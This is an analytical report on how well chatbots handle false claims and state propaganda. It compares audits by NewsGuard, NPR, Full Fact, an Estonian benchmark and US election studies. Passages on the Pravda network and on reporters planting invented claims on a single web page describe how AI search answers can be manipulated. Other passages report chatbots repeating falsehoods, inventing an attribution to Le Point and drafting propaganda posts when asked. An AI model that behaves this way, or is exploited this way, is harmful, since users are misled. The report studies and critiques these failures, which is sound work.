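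NewsGuard (2025) reported in September 2025 that the share of false answers had almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. The table compares those two months with three others. The figures for the first edition come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, the June 2025 figures from NewsGuard's report for that month (2025), and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

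| Edition | False | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots stopped declining questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) describes a tradeoff in which chatbots with web search no longer declined to answer because their training data was too old, but treated unreliable pages as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals also made the answers to some prompts more accurate.

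The table shows that debunks rose by 14 percentage points and false answers by 17, as refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among only the prompts that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. On that measure, about half of the 17-point increase came from answering more prompts. Even the remaining increase may overstate the decline in quality, because the 2024 chatbots had probably declined the harder questions. NewsGuard also publishes a broader failure rate that counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%. The same results can therefore be reported as a doubling of false answers or as an improvement, depending on whether refusals count as failures.

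The size of the increase also depends on the starting month. Measured from the first edition, the rate of false answers rose by 5 points instead of 17. It rose by 15 points from July to August 2025 alone, almost as much as in the whole year. Products rarely change that much in a month, but the ten claims do, and a few difficult ones can change the average a lot. The rate was a little over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

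Scores for single chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) gives the August 2025 rates as 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini, which is 3 and 5 false answers out of 30. If the prompts were a random sample, 3 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 27%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 30 prompts cover only ten claims. Perplexity's rise from no false answers to 46% is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, although the two tests used different claims.

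### Neutral questions and loaded ones

Prompt wording strongly affected the results of NewsGuard's audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. According to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*, NewsGuard found false information in about 10% of answers to neutral prompts, 60% of answers to leading prompts and 80% of answers to malicious ones. Le Chat's published error rate in English was 50%, which equals the average of the three. An audit that used only neutral and leading prompts, in equal numbers, would have reported 35%.

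The malicious prompts asked the chatbot to turn the false claim into social media posts. A chatbot can identify a claim as false and still write the post, so a failure here is evidence about how readily it helps propagandists, but only weak evidence about whether it can tell true from false. Leading prompts are more relevant because real users often start from a false belief, and a chatbot that accepts the belief has failed to correct it.

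Some observers have objected that such prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is deliberate, because some people do use chatbots to confirm what they already think or to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to include the prompts, but the combined rate does not show how likely an ordinary user is to get a false answer, because NewsGuard gives each kind of prompt a third of the total regardless of how often people ask it. Other auditors have found the same sensitivity to wording. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on emerging news that revealed "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

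### NPR's comparison with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots with ordinary web search, since a chatbot's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how people would fare otherwise. NewsGuard provided 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. For each narrative, NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one leading question ("why did this happen?").

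In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three sometimes place above their results.

NPR then judged each AI answer on three criteria: whether it began by correctly answering the question or challenging its premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three was classed as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled", which NPR also counted as a kind of failure.

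The chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. ChatGPT also pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to originate from Chinese state media. Models showed very little of this kind of source discernment in the Learn2Discern experiment, though a single answer does not show how common it is.

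The AI summaries did worse as a group, although they too debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions but Bing for fewer than 15, so Bing's result is based on a smaller sample.

To compare chatbots and AI summaries with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search pages, and AI summaries failed more often. This standard is lenient toward both search pages and chatbots. A search page passes if it has one good link among several bad ones, even if the user clicks a bad one, and a chatbot can avoid a complete failure by adding a caveat late in its answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian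 soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Counting only complete failures also favors chatbots over summaries, because chatbots gave muddled answers more often.

NPR wrote in its headline that chatbots did "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard presented similar figures as an alarming failure. In NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, chatbots also debunked 75% of the claims, even though a third of the prompts were malicious. NPR used no malicious prompts, so its test was probably easier, and the two figures are not evidence of progress over the year. They don't rule out progress either, because the tests used different claims and chatbots.

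Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. The second point is surely right and applies to every audit in this section. A system that fails on 25% of selected propaganda could still have a very low failure rate across everything people ask.

### Before and after the fact-check

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it, when the models had least to draw on, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It did not report how many answers it had checked, so there is no error rate to compare with NewsGuard's.

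Most of the errors involved pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. These questions partly test whether a model can identify an image, which is a different skill from weighing testimony.

After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, every model that had been wrong about it got it right in the second round of questions. Others cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected themselves. So the models could not recognise the falsehood from the evidence first available, but they could use a trusted verdict once it existed, much as GPT-4o did with PolitiFact's verdicts. However, two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of the Earth as real after the fact-check appeared. Grok dropped a false quotation it had attributed to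 Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested the models through the API, which software developers use, and not through the products that most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair objections to the error count, although a model that cannot open a link should report the failure instead of describing the picture. Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But it did so after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were already online, so the retest does not show what Gemini's users would have read on the first day.

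In October, Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a test in which staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive questions no model repeated the central misinformation. But models sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, answers were clearly inconsistent from one occasion to another.

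An audit that asks each question once will miss such changes. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, a single test has an 80% chance of marking it correct, but someone who asked daily for ten weeks would get about 14 wrong answers. Users can't see this variation from one answer, and a model that sounds equally confident every day gives no hint of it.

### Russian narratives in Estonia

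The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government sponsors, released a benchmark in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute tested 60 models in three languages with 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives. The questions were neutral, biased or manipulative. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated its scoring.

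Anthropic's Claude models took the top places. Mistral's models, including the newest, ranked in the bottom third, and all four were prone to using Russian propaganda, according to BB.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026). A Claude model may prefer answers that resemble its own, but NewsGuard's human analysts also found the fewest false answers from Claude in August 2025, so such a preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

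Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) quotes the benchmark's aim as avoiding "positions on topics that the Russian Federation uses in its strategic narratives". Some of those positions are plainly false factual claims, while others may be opinions or selective emphasis. A high score is evidence that a model's answers fit the Estonian institute's view of these subjects. Where that view concerns a documented fact, such as who shelled a town, the score is also some evidence that the answers are true.

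### Election rules

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers tested questions with less room for dispute. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out the study behind the story for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises it. The study covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

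In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

Anthropic replied that part of the research had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

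A chatbot can get a registration deadline wrong even when nobody has lied. The rules differ between states and change between elections, so many web pages are out of date or apply to another state. States United's *AI and Elections* makes this point about its own tests of voter questions. CyberScoop reports that when the group repeated them in 2026 in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, both models it tested made no errors. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. An audit that checked only whether each statement was true would have missed these omissions.

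Deception becomes a concern again when the questions are about the candidates themselves. When Dewey Square Group's researchers asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources. Reliable outlets have often not covered these criticisms.

### Why the rankings disagree

Claude did best in two of these audits and worst in the voting study. Gemini had the second-lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Two months later, it came last in a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, according to Tech Brew (2025). Perplexity repeated 46% of the false claims in NewsGuard's audit but did best in the broadcasters' study, with significant problems in 30% of its answers.

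Much of the disagreement comes from what the auditors scored. In the broadcasters' study, 72% of Gemini's answers had missing or wrong attributions, but an answer can correctly debunk a hoax without citing anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' election answers contained a factual error, but 90% of the same answers "failed" once bias and choice of sources also counted. The 36% figure is the more relevant one for whether chatbots tell true from false, though it counts an answer as wrong if even one detail was.

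### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 news sites based in Moscow. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, writes in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week to dominate search engines and reach AI models rather than human readers. By NewsGuard's count, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which spread 207 false claims. The network writes almost nothing itself, and a Propastop analysis of 1,799 articles published by its Estonian branch over three months found material republished from Russian state media, military bloggers and anonymous Telegram channels (cited in Global Disinformation Index, 2026).

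In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had carried. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time and often cited the network's pages. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "infecting" the models through repetition, a tactic that some call LLM grooming. In January, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

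That is good evidence of an intention, but it is harder to establish whether the network achieved it, because its articles are copies. A chatbot that repeats a claim and cites a Pravda page might have repeated the claim without Pravda, since the outlet that Pravda copied also published it. Some chatbots seem to have done this later that spring. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) put the failure rate on the network's claims at 24%, including refusals. Sadeghi writes that some chatbots had by then stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian narratives, citing other unreliable sites.

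### Data voids

The rival explanation is that chatbots cite such sites mainly where they find little else. Microsoft researchers call a topic a "data void" when the available information about it is scarce, missing or deeply flawed. A chatbot that searches for an invented event will find the pages of whoever invented it, since honest outlets have no reason to cover something that didn't happen.

Sadeghi's own examples fit this explanation well. Chatbots were reliable about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively in many languages, and only the Chinese model DeepSeek failed to identify it as a Russian atrocity. They were unreliable about "Jepp Hansen", an invented Danish pilot said to have died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Before the story appeared, there was little online under that name beyond mentions of an obscure 19th-century immigrant. Sadeghi treats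 voids as openings that propagandists exploit, so the two explanations are compatible up to a point, but they differ on how much the volume of articles matters. If volume were decisive, 3.6 million articles should have had some effect on answers about well-covered subjects too. The void explanation instead attributes most of the effect in the Jepp Hansen case to the first few pages about him.

Several findings favour data voids, where reliable sources are scarce, as the explanation for chatbots repeating propaganda. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, described by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. In Full Fact's retests, one article filling a void was sometimes enough to correct several models. NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned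 sites at about the same rate as ordinary search results did. This suggests that the chatbots got the propaganda from web searches, where voids matter most, rather than from training.

The amount of reliable text in a language can't fully explain how often chatbots repeat false claims or decline to answer in that language. In a seven-language audit by NewsGuard, whose results the Social Science Research Council reproduces, chatbots did one or the other 55% of the time in Russian and 51% in Chinese, compared with 43% in English. Reliable reporting on the subjects tested is scarcer in Russian and Chinese than in English. But the rate in French was only 34%, even though reliable text is also far scarcer in French than in English.

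State control of the press may be a separate factor. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. There is plenty of text in that situation, but the government has shaped most of it, so "void" is not a good description.

None of these audits measured what the Pravda network added. Measuring that would require asking a chatbot the same questions with and without the network's pages in its search results, as researchers do with planted pages in the laboratory. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agreement between different pages helped an attacker far more than repeating one page, so the network's many site names may help it more than its millions of copies. Its effect through training data is even harder for outsiders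 to test, but the volume of copies that seems to add little in search might matter there, because the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the training data.

Journalists have run cleaner tests on a small scale by planting false claims themselves. Typically, a reporter invents a harmless achievement, describes it on their own website, waits for search engines to find the page, and then asks chatbots and AI search about it. Some products have repeated the invention as fact. The cause is clear because the claim did not exist anywhere before the reporter published it. These tests also show that a single page can be enough, without a network of 150 sites.

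In these demonstrations, the reporter invents an achievement that nobody else has written about and nobody has a reason to deny. They are therefore weak evidence about claims that others have checked or would dispute. They also can't show how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts make poor stories. The conditions are realistic, though, for claims about an unknown company or a private person.

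### Auditors, companies and repeated tests

NewsGuard sells products meant to address the problem it measures, so it has an interest in the results. Sadeghi's article promotes FAILSafe, a feed of debunked claims that AI companies can buy, and the company has since launched its own answer service, NewsGuard AI. NewsGuard advertises that service by saying that the leading models spread false claims 35% of the time "on average", but that figure is for August 2025 alone and is the highest monthly result in the table above. NPR's test reduces this concern because NPR's journalists scored the answers, but they still relied on NewsGuard's claims and fact-checks. Full Fact has a similar but milder interest in the finding that chatbots improve after reading its articles, though it listed the individual errors so that anyone can check them.

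The companies have an interest in the opposite result, and they can change their products between tests. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. If NPR repeated its 30 questions now, the products would score better, even if they handled other falsehoods no better than before.

NewsGuard avoids this by choosing new claims for each edition and testing them in the month they are spreading. This makes its results hard to compare over time, since nobody knows whether August's ten claims were harder than July's. An auditor could keep a fixed set of questions secret, but false claims about the news become outdated within weeks as fact-checks appear. Answers may also depend on who is asking. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, by Hsu, reports that Adam Berinsky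 and others are studying this for election questions and say it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.
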